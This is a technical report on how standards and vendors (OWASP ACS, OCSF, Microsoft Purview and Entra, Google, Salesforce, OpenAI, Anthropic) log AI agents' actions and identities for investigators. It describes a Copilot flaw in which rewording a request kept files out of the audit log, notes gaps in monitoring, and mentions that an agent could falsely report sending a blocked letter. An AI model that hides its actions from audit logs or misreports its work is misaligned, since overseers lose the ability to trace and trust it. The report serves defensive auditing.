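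The Trace layer records these steps by extending OpenTelemetry and OCSF. The verdicts could be its most useful addition because they record which rule applied and what happened. PeasantsAI's *ocsf mapping*, from the Joch project, which uses such hooks, includes an event in which version 3 of a policy denied a request to create a support ticket for lack of the required approval. An investigator would learn far more from that event than from a four-minute gap in a trace. However, Joch stores the details in tags and classes messages between agents as Network Activity, whereas OWASP uses `unmapped` and API Activity, so a rule written for one would not work on the other.

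Inspect extends CycloneDX, SPDX and SWID, three existing formats for listing software components, to produce an agent bill of materials. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* describes this as an inventory of the agent's models, tools, memory, knowledge sources and connections to other agents, which updates whenever one of them changes. An investigator could use it to check whether the renewal assistant had a new mail tool on the day of the complaint. OWASP lists the CycloneDX version as a working draft and marks the SPDX and SWID versions "help wanted".

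The Agent Control Standard (ACS) looks like a continuation of AOS under a new name that puts more emphasis on control. Both have the same three layers, Guardian Agent and underlying formats, although the ACS launch announcement does not mention AOS. On 2 September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received ACS as a donation. Its *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* presents the standard as a way to write policies once and use them across agent frameworks.

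There is little evidence yet that anyone outside the project relies on ACS. No company owns the specification and its licence lets anyone use it, but both coordinators named at the launch, Michael Bargury and Rock Lambros, work for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. At the time of the donation, the head of WitnessAI, a new sponsor of the OWASP project, called ACS an important step but did not say that WitnessAI's products implement it. Joch, which is outside the project, uses the hooks, but its event format is different, so it is weaker evidence that a shared standard has been adopted.

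The software is also at an early stage. A copy of the Agent Control Standard (ACS) repository describes version 0.1 as a public preview made up mostly of definitions. The sample Guardian Agent and the software that converts ACS events to OCSF are planned for version 1, and agents that support the deny and modify verdicts are not planned until version 3. The copy may lag behind the main project, but a company should still test whether its agent platform enforces a verdict before relying on one.

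### Work at NIST, ISO, the IETF and the ITU

In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on the security of AI agents in January 2026 and opened an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. That month, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents that includes questions about auditing. NIST plans further reports that adapt its security controls to AI systems. The request for comments and the concept paper are early steps, and neither sets a format for agent logs.

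In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated ISO/IEC 24970, a draft standard on logging by AI systems. It covers AI systems in general, so a company would still need a way to record the delegations and tool calls specific to agents.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published a standard for delegation in 2020. RFC 8693 lets an access token name both a user and the program acting for that user. Dana's token could name Dana as the subject and the renewal assistant as the actor. This helps an investigator only if the contract store copies both names into its log. Several Internet-Drafts propose extensions for AI agents, but anyone can submit a draft, and drafts are not standards unless the IETF approves them.

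OCSF is moving slowly toward international approval. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations body for communication technology, has had a project on shared security data formats since September 2019. ITU's *Vendor agnostic security data schemas for integrated cyber defence solutions* (2019) still listed the project as "under study" in February 2026. AWS reported that member states had backed OCSF in December 2025 and expected ratification by June 2026, but ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) does not list OCSF among the texts the security group approved or advanced at its June meeting.

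The draft was still changing after that. In ITU's *X.icd-schemas* (2026), dated 26 August and written for a September meeting, the United Kingdom, Amazon and Cisco proposed a tenth revision to match OCSF 1.9.0 and repair the draft's catalogue of event classes. Russia sent the same meeting a paper whose title refers to "critical issues" in the draft (ITU, 2026). Companies can use OCSF without the ITU's approval, but governments often build ITU standards into their own rules, so the delay matters more to governments.

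The ITU has also started work on agents directly. At its June meeting, it added a common data model for agent identity to its programme and set up a focus group on trust and identity for humans and agents, which plans to first meet in November. These projects could eventually supply the identity fields that OCSF's AI profile lacks.

Standards also need to address who keeps which records. Google recommends that the operator of an agent log its inputs, tool calls, parameters and outputs, along with intermediate reasoning where feasible. OpenAI has proposed giving users a ledger of the agent's actions so that they can check the work without approving every step. For example, a user would need to see that the agent opened one contract and sent one letter. The operator's log would also contain search terms and the text of emails, so it would need its own protection from attackers and curious colleagues.

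### Who decides what is anomalous

None of these standards defines anomalous behaviour for an agent, although some come close. Mungel writes that OCSF releases 1.5 to 1.7 help security teams by flagging unusual behaviour. A format can give a product a place to report unusual behaviour, but the product still needs its own method for detecting it. NHIMG's glossary entry *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework* likewise says that OCSF does not replace behavioural analysis. An AOS example assigns a risk score of 8.5 to an agent's access to customers' personal data but gives no formula or scale.

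ACS policies are closer to detection rules, but each company writes its own policies. One example policy denies any request that would cost more than $50. If an agent's requests normally cost $2, a sudden $45 request would still pass that check.

NIST's catalogue of controls, the source of the earlier list of audit contents, lets each organization decide what activity to look for. Control AU-6 requires staff to review audit records for "organization-defined inappropriate or unusual activity", so a federal agency and a software company can both follow it while looking for different things.

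In practice, vendors write the detection rules. *What's New in New-Scale July 2026* (Chelmo, 2026) reports that the security company Exabeam added more than 50 detections for agent behaviour in that release, bringing its total to 90. Two companies could therefore send identical OCSF events to different products and receive different alerts.

There is good reason not to standardise the thresholds, because what is normal depends on the agent's task. A standard could still define how to write down a baseline, including the agent's task, its permitted tools, the usual number of records and the period the figures cover. The agent bill of materials already lists the tools, so using a tool outside it would be a clear departure. But in OWASP's example, this inventory automatically adds a new PDF tool when the agent discovers one. A company using the inventory as a baseline would therefore have to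 keep the approved version separate from the current one.

Shared examples of bad behaviour might come sooner than a shared definition of normal behaviour. TechRepublic's *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* describes draft guidelines from the Linux Foundation for confidentially collecting reports of agent incidents and near misses and turning them into warnings for other organisations. These reports could help vendors test their rules against the same cases, even if each company kept its own definition of normal.

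The table compares what the main standards define. "Authority" means whom an agent acted for and within what limits, and "integrity" means that the record is protected against tampering.

| Standard | Event fields | Authority | Integrity | Detection rules | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions | Yes | No | No | No | In development in August 2026 |
| OCSF with its AI profile | Yes | Actor and AI role, but no delegation field in the profile | None in the profile | No | AI profile released March 2026; ITU text still a draft in August |
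| AOS and ACS | Yes, through OpenTelemetry and OCSF | Policy verdicts; work on identity under way | None in the OCSF mapping | No, companies supply policies | Early public preview |
| NIST's audit controls | Required contents, but no common field names | Identities involved, but no delegation | Yes | No, each organisation defines unusual activity | Published |
| IETF RFC 8693 | No | Yes, names the user and the acting program in a token | Not for logs | No | Published in 2020 |

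## What workplace software logs about its agents

A company that uses an AI assistant in its office software has little control over the format of the logs. The software's maker decides which events and fields to record, and gives administrators some settings to adjust. Some products log agents by default, but others record nothing until an administrator turns collection on. A company that turns it on only after an incident has no record of that incident.

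### What Microsoft records when Copilot answers

Copilot is Microsoft's assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. Purview, Microsoft's set of compliance tools, holds the audit log for an organisation's entire Microsoft 365 environment. If the organisation has auditing on, Microsoft logs each Copilot interaction with no further setup or extra charge. The same applies to agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making them. To log AI applications from other companies, an administrator must first turn on pay-as-you-go billing.

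Suppose Dana's company built the renewal assistant in Copilot Studio and keeps its mail and contracts in Microsoft 365. The entry for Dana's request would look roughly like this, with invented values and many fields left out.

```
{
  "Operation": "CopilotInteraction",
  "CreationTime": "2026-09-14T10:42:26",
  "UserId": "dana@example.com",
  "AppHost": "Teams",
  "AgentName": "renewal-assistant",
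  "AgentVersion": "2.3",
  "AccessedResources": [
    { "Type": "email", "ID": "mail_5518", "Action": "Read",
      "XPIADetected": false },
    { "Type": "docx", "Name": "Contract C-2087.docx",
      "SensitivityLabelId": "label_confidential",
      "Action": "Read", "XPIADetected": false } ],
  "Messages": [
    { "ID": "msg_01", "isPrompt": true },
    { "ID": "msg_02", "isPrompt": false } ]
}
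```

An investigator could learn much more from this record than from a "file opened" line. Dana and the agent have separate fields, and the email and the contract are listed together under the request that led to them. The sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", that the company puts on a document. `XPIADetected` is true if Microsoft's software found an attempted prompt injection in that email or file, so it could help an investigator identify the message that misled the agent. If the value is false, the software found no injection, but it may have missed one.

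The common fields that Microsoft lists don't include the mail search terms, the limits Dana set or an approval of the draft. If Dana approves the draft in the chat, the approval is just another prompt and would probably get its own entry, because one entry usually covers one prompt and the answers to it.

The `Messages` field holds identifiers and flags, not the text of messages. Microsoft's training material describes the field as showing prompts and responses, but its page on Copilot Studio says the audit log contains only the ID of the conversation thread. The Copilot Studio description fits the field's definition. A separate Purview tool, Data Security Posture Management for AI, tries to fetch the matching text when an administrator opens an event.

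Microsoft keeps prompts and responses in the user's mailbox. Legal staff can search them with Purview's eDiscovery tools, which find and preserve electronic evidence for court cases. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), from Office 365 for IT Pros, a blog and e-book for administrators, examined some of these mailbox records. They listed the files Copilot had consulted and contained an easily decoded copy of the exchange.

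Because the event and the text are stored separately, a company can delete one and keep the other. Microsoft explains how to set the text's retention period to zero days. Purview would then still show that Dana used the assistant and that it read the contract, but Dana's instructions would be gone. Some companies may prefer that. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that a party to a lawsuit could demand every file Copilot consulted, however briefly, because the records show that each might be relevant.

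### Logs of building and managing agents

The renewal assistant may have behaved differently on the day of the complaint because someone had changed it. Copilot Studio logs how people build agents separately from how they use them. It records events when someone creates, publishes or shares an agent, changes how it signs in, or adds or edits a component such as a skill. One action can trigger several events, so the number of events can exceed the number of changes. Customers can't stop Copilot Studio from collecting these events, but they can turn off the audit log in Purview.

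Logging is less complete for agents in use. Copilot Studio does not record audit events for some of the channels people use to reach its agents, or for users without a Microsoft 365 licence. A company could find gaps by sending a test request through each channel and checking whether it appears in the log.

A third set of events covers administrators' actions. Microsoft (2025) announced that from late October 2025 Purview would log when an administrator blocks, deploys, updates or removes an agent, and that publishing and changes to tenant-wide settings would follow in November. Logging is on by default. The systems engineer Tobias Asböck tested it in early 2026 for Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* and found entries only for agents made in Copilot Studio. When an administrator blocked one of Microsoft's prebuilt agents, the log recorded nothing, and Asböck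 could not trace the history of an outside company's agent that someone had deployed by mistake. Microsoft's announcement does not mention this limit. Asböck also found that the same kind of search over 90 days of records took 7 minutes on one day and 3 hours and 20 minutes on another.

Agent 365 is Microsoft's system for managing agents across a company. An agent running under it has its own account, and Microsoft tells administrators to audit the agent as they would a user. Auditing starts automatically and covers the agent's exchanges with people, tools and other agents. To apply most other protections, such as rules against data leaks, an administrator has to add the agent to each policy.

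Microsoft's documentation describes two behaviours of Agent 365 agents that could mislead an investigator. Documents the agents create do not inherit the sensitivity labels of their sources, so a letter based on a confidential contract would have no label in the log. An agent also gets no notice when a data-leak rule blocks its message. It could tell Dana that it had sent the letter when it never left the company, and the transcript would contain that false report.

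### The renewal letter in two companies' logs

If another company ran the database of customer accounts, Microsoft and that company would each hold part of the audit trail of Dana's run.

| Tool call | In Purview | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Search mail | The emails used, but no search terms | Nothing |
| Open the account | Perhaps the name of the plugin that connects to the database | The database's own log |
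| Open the contract | File name, action and sensitivity label | Nothing |
| Write the draft | A file, if the agent saved one; otherwise only a message ID | The text, in Dana's mailbox |
| Send the letter | The agent's reply to Dana, as a message ID | The mail server's log and the recipient's inbox |

The second row is the weak point. According to its documentation, Purview logs references to the Microsoft 365 files that an agent used, which doesn't include an account in an outside database. The database's own log should have an entry for access to the account, under whichever login the plugin uses. If each employee connects with a personal login, the entry has Dana's name on it. If the company set up one shared login for the assistant, the entry doesn't show which employee made the request.

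The common fields in Purview include no identifier that the database would also record, so an investigator has to match the two logs by time. Purview's timestamp gives the time, in UTC, when the software wrote the log entry. If Dana and two colleagues asked for renewal letters in the same few minutes through a shared login, the times alone would not show whose request led the assistant to open each account. The investigator would need the text of the three conversations to see which customer each employee had named.

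If the assistant ran under Agent 365, the audit log should include its call to the database. However, Microsoft's eDiscovery and retention tools cover only the exchanges between agents and people. A legal hold on the assistant's records would preserve Dana's request and the answer, but not necessarily the account details that the database returned.

### Copilot's missing audit entries

Until August 2025, Copilot could summarise a file without naming it in the audit log. Zack Korman, the technology chief of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed this on 4 July 2025 while testing a product that relied on the log. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman writes that a user could keep a file's name out of the log by slightly rewording a request, and that the omission could also happen by chance. An employee about to leave for a competitor could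 have read company files this way without the log naming them.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once. By 10 July Copilot behaved differently, although Microsoft's tracking page still listed the report as "reproducing". On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a known security flaw, first because customers did not have to install anything, and then because it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the problem. heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that Microsoft had informed neither the affected customers nor the public.

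Korman concedes that the decision about the CVE number matches Microsoft's written policy, but argues that hospitals and other regulated customers needed to know their logs might be incomplete. That argument is strong, because customers cannot tell from reading a log that an entry is missing. Michael Bargury of Zenity, who later became one of the coordinators of the Agent Control Standard, had found and disclosed the gap a year before Korman's report.

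On 22 August, Office 365 for IT Pros published a test of the same kind of request, and the audit record listed the files Copilot had reviewed. The test confirms that the fix worked for the method Korman had described, but it cannot rule out other gaps. The fix does not correct older records, so if a file is missing from a log from before 18 August 2025, a company cannot conclude that nobody read it through Copilot.

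Investigators can also miss Copilot's activity even when the log is complete. Korman points out that when Copilot reads a file, the log records it under a `CopilotInteraction` event rather than `FileAccessed`, the usual event when a person opens a file. A search for `FileAccessed` alone would miss every file Copilot read.

### Google Workspace and Gemini Enterprise

Google records the use of its assistant, Gemini, in one log and the files and emails Gemini reads in others. Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* defines an event for each use of a Gemini feature, with labels such as `suggest_full_replies`. Google (2024) added an "item content accessed" event to the log for Drive, its file store, to record each file that Gemini reads to answer a user. Google added a similar event for messages to Gmail's log in 2025, according to *Updates to Gmail log events*, thenote.app's summary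 of Google's announcement. If Dana's company used Google's products, an investigator would look for the contract in the Drive log and the customer's emails in the Gmail log.

An administrator's search tools depend on the edition of Workspace. In 2025, Google opened the Gmail log to customers who had lacked the more advanced investigation tool (*Updates to Gmail log events*). According to Google, an administrator has to turn on sharing before storing or routing the logs in Google Cloud.

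The feature labels do not clearly separate what people do from what the software does in the background. In a 2026 forum post, *Which action fields should be excluded when measuring human actions using Gemini*, a customer who wanted to count human clicks and prompts asked which labels to leave out, because some seemed to come from automated steps. A security team would face the same problem working out how often an employee normally uses Gemini.

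Administrators can use Vault, Google's tool for legal records, to search and export prompts and responses from the separate Gemini app, according to Suitebriar's *Google Vault now supports the Gemini app*. The article reposts a notice from Google, which does not mention the Gemini features inside Docs or Gmail.

Google's *View security and audit findings* describes logs for Agent Platform, which is related to Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for creating and running a company's own agents. Model Armor, a filter for prompts and responses, logs an event when it detects malicious content or a policy breach. Cloud Audit Logs record who changed an agent's permissions, and when. Neither would record an ordinary tool call that breaks no policy.

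Buyers have few independent sources for comparing products. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, gathers public information about agents under standard headings. Its entry *Gemini Enterprise* tells readers to "assume" that a customer can monitor usage through the Google Cloud console. It lists "None found" for the product's containment measures, the risks Google evaluated, its internal safety results and any outside testing. It also reports that users can see a summary of the model's reasoning and stop an agent at any time.

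"None found" is evidence about what a company discloses, so Google may have tested the product thoroughly without publishing the results. The assumption about monitoring is probably right, given the logs Google describes elsewhere. Still, monitoring is so basic that having to assume it suggests a buyer should ask the vendor for a sample log from a real run before signing a contract.

### Salesforce Agentforce

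Agentforce is the agent product of Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records. Once an administrator turns on Agent Platform Tracing, it writes a span for every action an agent takes (Salesforce, 2026). The spans go into Data 360, Salesforce's data store, which the customer must also have active. Users need a separate permission to query the spans.

Session tracing records the conversation as well as the actions. Salesforce includes the user's inputs in this data, whereas OpenTelemetry's conventions leave text out unless someone opts in. A company that turns on Salesforce's session tracing to measure performance will therefore also collect what its staff and customers type. In a 2024 guide to the feedback data for its earlier assistant, Salesforce warned that reports show a gap for any period when collection was off.

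Exporting the traces is still awkward. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes an interface that returns one session per request, and only if the session began in the previous 72 hours. To collect an hour's sessions, a company has to query Data 360 for a list and then request each one. If an agent sent a letter on Thursday morning and a complaint about it arrived on Monday, the interface would no longer return the session, and the investigator would have to search Data 360 directly.

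The outside database in Dana's case could well be Salesforce, but Agentforce tracing would not help much because it covers Salesforce's own agents, and Dana's assistant runs on Microsoft's systems. The investigator would need Salesforce's ordinary access records for the account.

### ChatGPT and Claude for business

Employees build OpenAI's workspace agents in ChatGPT and share them with colleagues. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* notes that the agents were off by default for Enterprise customers at launch. By default, an agent must ask a person before it changes anything in a connected application, but its builder can set this to "Never ask".

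The logs, available through OpenAI's Compliance Platform, include the start, completion or failure of each run, the agent's messages, its use of memory, and changes to the schedules and triggers that start it, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). Each call to a connected application produces one event for the request and another for its completion. If Dana's run had a request to send mail but no completion, the investigator would know the agent had tried to send the letter and something had probably gone wrong. OpenAI describes the stored data about these calls as metadata, so a customer should check whether it includes details such as search terms.

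OpenAI delivers the events in files that nobody can alter, nearly always within 30 minutes. It guarantees to deliver each event at least once, so some arrive twice. A company that doesn't use the event IDs to remove duplicates will overcount its agents' actions. OpenAI offers these logs to Enterprise and Edu customers but not to those on the cheaper Business plan, who can also run workspace agents.

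Owners of a Claude Enterprise organisation can export an audit log of events such as sign-ins, uploads and new chats. Anthropic leaves out the titles and text of chats, except that the event for renaming a chat includes its new name. The Compliance API provides fuller records, but the organisation's primary owner has to enable it. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, its event feed does not include events from before it was enabled.

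The Compliance API's coverage of Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, has changed quickly. In February 2026, Claude for Operators' *Audit & Compliance* warned that Enterprise records did not capture Cowork sessions. Anthropic later added the sessions as a beta feature, and its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* acknowledged that this closed a gap. The FAQ now describes the feature as stable for Cowork.

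If Dana had used Cowork, the company could retrieve a transcript with the request, the answers, and the input and result of each tool call. By default, Anthropic cuts each input or result at 10,000 bytes, so a reviewer might have to ask for the rest of a long contract. If Cowork had read the contract as a PDF on Dana's computer, the transcript would contain only a placeholder. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* also lists the model's reasoning, the standing instructions and the definitions of the available tools as omitted. Without those definitions, an investigator could see which tools Cowork used but not which others it could have chosen.

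When a session runs on an employee's machine, Anthropic builds the transcript from the requests that reach its servers. So if Cowork runs a script that changes files on a laptop, the transcript may not show the changes unless the script reports them back. The interface also omits sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that run through another cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock.

Anthropic does not list approvals among the contents of a transcript. Cowork's optional OpenTelemetry export does include them, and it distinguishes actions the user approved from those that went ahead under existing permissions, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. The export sends no data until an administrator enters a collector's address, and current versions leave out the text unless the company opts in. A company that wants both a user's approvals and the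 full conversation therefore needs the export and the transcript, whose records it can match by user.

A company that uses several assistants can combine some of these records. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists Purview among dozens of products that can import Claude's records.

### Agents in Slack channels

Many people can give instructions to the same agent in Slack. OpenAI's agents have to use shared connections there because Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in. If Dana asked an agent in a Slack channel to open a contract, the document store would record the shared account rather than Dana's. OpenAI warns builders not to use a personal account for the shared connection, since colleagues could then act through it.

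Employees call Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, by mentioning it in a channel. Anthropic treats a session that starts this way as belonging to the agent. A separate field identifies the person who started the session, but it can be empty. Filtering the list of sessions by user leaves out every session that belongs to an agent, so a reviewer looking for sessions that an employee started in Slack has to retrieve the whole list and check that field.

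Anthropic also deletes these transcripts when someone deletes the channel in Slack, removes the channel from Claude Tag or disconnects the workspace. It advises customers to export anything they must keep before taking any of these steps.

### How long the records last

The longest retention period is more than 70 times the shortest, and the text of a conversation is often kept for a different length of time than the event record.

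| Record | How long it remains available |
|---|---|
| Purview audit entries | 180 days by default; up to 365 days with an E5 licence, according to Topedia |
| Purview entries for other companies' AI applications | 180 days, once the customer turns on billing |
| Text of Copilot conversations | As long as the company's policy allows, down to zero days |
| Gemini events in Workspace | Up to 180 days, starting from 20 June 2025 |
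| ChatGPT compliance logs | 30 days |
| Claude audit log export | The previous 180 days |
| Claude Compliance API event feed | 6 years |
| Cowork transcripts from employees' machines | 6 years by default, or the customer's own period; at most 30 days for organisations set up for US health-privacy rules |
| Cowork transcripts from the cloud | No default limit |

These retention periods matter for work such as contract renewals, which may happen once a year. If the customer doesn't notice another company's prices in the letter until the next renewal is due, a standard Purview entry will have expired six months earlier. The ChatGPT logs will have expired within weeks of the letter, unless the company copied them to its own storage, as OpenAI advises customers who need longer retention to do.

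The copying has to be reliable too. Cyberhaven, a data-security company that collects ChatGPT logs for its customers, warns that if its connector is offline for more than 30 days, nobody can recover the missed events. Files that employees upload to a chat are available for only 48 hours, so the connector could miss some of them if it is offline over a weekend.

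## Identifying which agent acted and for whom

Keeping a log for years does not help an investigator if its entries leave out who acted. If a mail server entry names only Dana, the investigator cannot tell whether Dana sent the letter by hand or the agent sent it through Dana's account. An entry that names only the agent does not show which employee asked for the letter.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), the delegation standard mentioned earlier, has terms for this difference. It uses "impersonation" when the program acts as Dana and the mail server cannot tell them apart, and "delegation" when the program represents Dana but keeps its own identity.

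### Three ways for an agent to sign in

In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses Dana's login. Dana signs in to the mail system, which gives the harness a token, a temporary credential that identifies Dana. The harness presents the token when it sends the letter. The mail server checks what Dana is allowed to do and logs Dana's name.

Alternatively, an administrator can create a service account, an account for software, that several agents share. The account needs access to everything that any of the agents' users might ask for. The mail server checks only the account's permissions, so an agent could open a contract for Dana that Dana has no right to see. Surapani and colleagues discuss this as the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

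With delegation, the agent has its own identity. The harness sends the company's identity service two tokens, one for Dana and one for the agent. The service checks that the agent may act for Dana and issues a new token with Dana as the subject and the agent as the actor. The token can also limit what the agent may do and for how long. The mail server checks the token and can log both names.

Here is roughly what the mail server would record in each case, with invented values.

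```
Borrowed login
10:46:50  send  to=buyer@customer.example
          user=dana@example.com

Shared service account
10:46:50  send  to=buyer@customer.example
          user=svc-office-agents

Own identity with delegation
10:46:50  send  to=buyer@customer.example
          user=dana@example.com  actor=renewal-assistant
          delegation=dlg_3307
```

The delegation number distinguishes Dana's request for the renewal letter from Dana's other request that morning, which was for a list of expiring contracts. RFC 8693 does not define such a number, so the company or its identity provider has to add one.

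Surapani and colleagues argue that an action with a valid credential but no link to a human request is more dangerous than one with no credential, because it passes every formal check. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

### Microsoft's Entra Agent ID

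Entra is the identity service behind Microsoft 365. Its Agent ID feature gives each agent an account with a unique identifier and a display name, according to Microsoft. The account can have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. Administrators create agents from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for all of its agents, which have no passwords or keys of their own. Presumably, anyone who stole a blueprint's credentials could act as any of its agents.

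An Entra agent can act for a signed-in user, act as itself, or use a separate user account made for it, which some systems require. According to Microsoft, the token always identifies the agent as the actor, but it identifies a human only when the agent acts for one. To get a token for acting on a user's behalf, the agent sends a request that combines a token from the blueprint with one from the user, as Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* shows.

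The security company Red Canary has published the records of one such action. Graeber's *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a May 2026 test in which an agent emailed an outside address about an invoice. The Purview entry contained the user's address and the identifiers of the agent and its blueprint. It omitted the agent's name, and the IP address it listed belonged to Microsoft.

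Graeber used the token's identifier to find two more records. The log of requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365, had the true IP address. The sign-in log had the agent's name, "Agent001". Together, the three records show which agent sent the email, for whom, when and from where. They also list the agent's permissions, which included reading and sending mail, but they do not record the task it was supposed to perform.

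Microsoft does not label a sign-in as "on behalf of" a user, so Graeber had to infer this from two fields. One marked the actor as an agent, and the other marked the subject as `notAgentic`, meaning human. An analyst who looked only at the second could wrongly conclude that no agent was involved.

Other Microsoft logs identify agents less clearly. In June 2026, Microsoft said its Graph logs recorded agents' requests as coming from applications, and requests from agents' user accounts as coming from users. By September, Entra's audit log had an `agentType` field to distinguish them. But Microsoft says a program reading this log through Graph must send an extra header to get the value for an agent's user account.

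The sponsor is also easy to mistake for the person who requested a task. A sales manager might sponsor the renewal assistant while Dana and twenty colleagues use it. Microsoft explains that Entra can transfer sponsorship automatically when a sponsor changes roles or leaves, so the sponsor may have changed between the sending of the letter and the investigation.

### Google's cryptographic identities

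Google announced a cryptographic ID for each agent at its April 2026 conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* (2026). Google Cloud builds the ID on SPIFFE, a standard for naming running software. Dana's assistant might have this one:

```
spiffe://agents.global.org-550077110033.system.id.goog/resources/
aiplatform/projects/4471902258/locations/europe-west4/
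reasoningEngines/renewal-assistant
```

A certificate proves the agent is entitled to the name. It lasts 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically. Google also ties the agent's tokens to the certificate, so a thief who copies a token cannot use it from another machine. Agents do not share an identity by default, unlike service accounts. When an agent acts for a user, Google's logs show both identities.

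Google derives the ID from the online resource that hosts the agent. If Dana's company deleted the assistant and deployed an identical copy, the copy would have a new ID. An investigator who searched only for the new ID would miss everything the original assistant did.

An agent's ID can also stay the same when someone replaces its model. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE identifies the container in which software runs, not the model inside it. They propose an identity that also covers the model, its measured behaviour and the person responsible for it. Until such a system is in use, a company can record the model's version beside the agent's ID.

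### When one agent starts another

Suppose the renewal assistant starts a second agent, called the contract reader, to find the price terms. RFC 8693 can represent this as follows:

1. Dana asks for the letter, and the identity service issues a token with Dana as the subject and the renewal assistant as the actor.
2. The assistant calls the contract reader and presents the token.
3. The contract reader exchanges it for a new token, in which the contract reader is the current actor and the assistant is the previous one.
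4. The contract reader presents the new token to the contract store.

The identity part of the final token would look like this.

```
{
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "contract-reader",
    "act": { "sub": "renewal-assistant" }
  },
  "aud": "contract-store",
  "scope": "contracts.read"
}
```

The outer `act` field holds the current actor, and each nested one holds an earlier actor. Under the standard, the contract store must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so they serve only as history.

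That history can easily be lost, because the standard has no rules for preserving it from one exchange to the next. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose such rules in an Internet-Draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The identity service creates a workflow identifier at the start and copies it into every later token. Each agent that acts joins the end of the chain, and nobody may remove or reorder earlier agents. In the stricter versions, each agent also signs its own step. Prasad and colleagues revised the draft in June, but it is not yet a standard.

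For Dana's letter, these details have to survive each step:

| Detail | Dana to assistant | Assistant to contract reader | Contract reader to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Dana | Dana | Dana |
| Current actor | None yet | Renewal assistant | Contract reader |
| Previous actor | None | None | Renewal assistant |
| Workflow identifier | `wf_3307` | `wf_3307` | `wf_3307` |
| Limits | One customer; send one letter after approval | Read one contract | Read one contract |
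| Trace ID | Created when the run starts | Same | Same |

The limits should narrow along the chain, since the contract reader doesn't need to send mail. If the contract reader used its own service account instead, the contract store would log the contract reader but not Dana or the assistant. Without the workflow identifier, the log would still contain all three names, but Dana's two requests that morning would be hard to tell apart.

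A complete chain can reveal more than a company wants to share. Some versions of Prasad and colleagues' proposal hide earlier agents from the next service, so an auditor would need the identity service's records to see them. A valid token also proves only one path. If the assistant had started three helpers, the contract reader's token would not reveal the other two, so an auditor would have to collect every token with the same workflow identifier.

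Delegation chains between companies are harder still, because each company has its own trust domain, with its own identity service. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) notes that existing methods assume a single trust domain and a chain of only a few steps.

### Agents that exist for seconds

The contract reader might run for five seconds and never run again. A company could give each such helper a new identity, but identity services were not designed for accounts this short-lived. Microsoft warns that requests may fail with "not found" errors if a program uses an agent identity immediately after creating it. It also limits some outside platforms to 250 agent identities per blueprint. A company on one of those platforms could reach the limit within days if it created a helper with its own identity for every letter.

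Reusing one identity for all the helpers avoids the limit, but then nobody can tell from the log which helper read which contract. The February version of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (IETF, 2026) requires each agent to have a unique identifier, because audit records depend on that identifier staying the same for as long as the identity exists. A working group has adopted the draft under another name.

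A sensible compromise is to give each kind of agent a lasting identity and each run a new number. Surapani and colleagues favour something similar, a stable identity record with narrow permissions that expire quickly. The log entry would then contain `contract-reader`, run 88214, and a separate record would show who started that run and with which tools. The company has to keep that record after the agent is gone.

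Permissions can outlast a short-lived agent too. Prasad and colleagues recommend tokens that expire after one to ten minutes. Even a one-minute token would remain valid for 55 seconds after the contract reader finished, and anyone who used a stolen copy in that time would appear in the log as an agent that no longer existed. Recording when each run ended would help an investigator notice the misuse.

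### What an auditor needs and what the records contain

An auditor who knows that the assistant acted for Dana still has to establish whether Dana authorised this particular letter. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that an audit must link the user's intent with the delegation, the authorisation and the action, and that existing logs often record isolated events. The table compares what an auditor would want to know about the letter with what three common kinds of record show.

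| What the auditor needs | OpenTelemetry agent spans | Copilot Studio audit record | Entra token and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who asked | No standard field | User ID, optional | Yes, if the agent acts for a user |
| Purpose of the task | Only in captured text | Only in the separate transcript | No |
| Permission used | No | No | Yes, such as "send mail" |
| Limits on the task | No | No | Permitted operations and expiry time, but no customer or recipient |
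| Approval of the letter | No standard field | No | Consent to use the agent, but not approval of the letter |

A valid Copilot Studio record could omit both the user and the agent, because the organisation's ID is the only mandatory field in Microsoft's list for these records.

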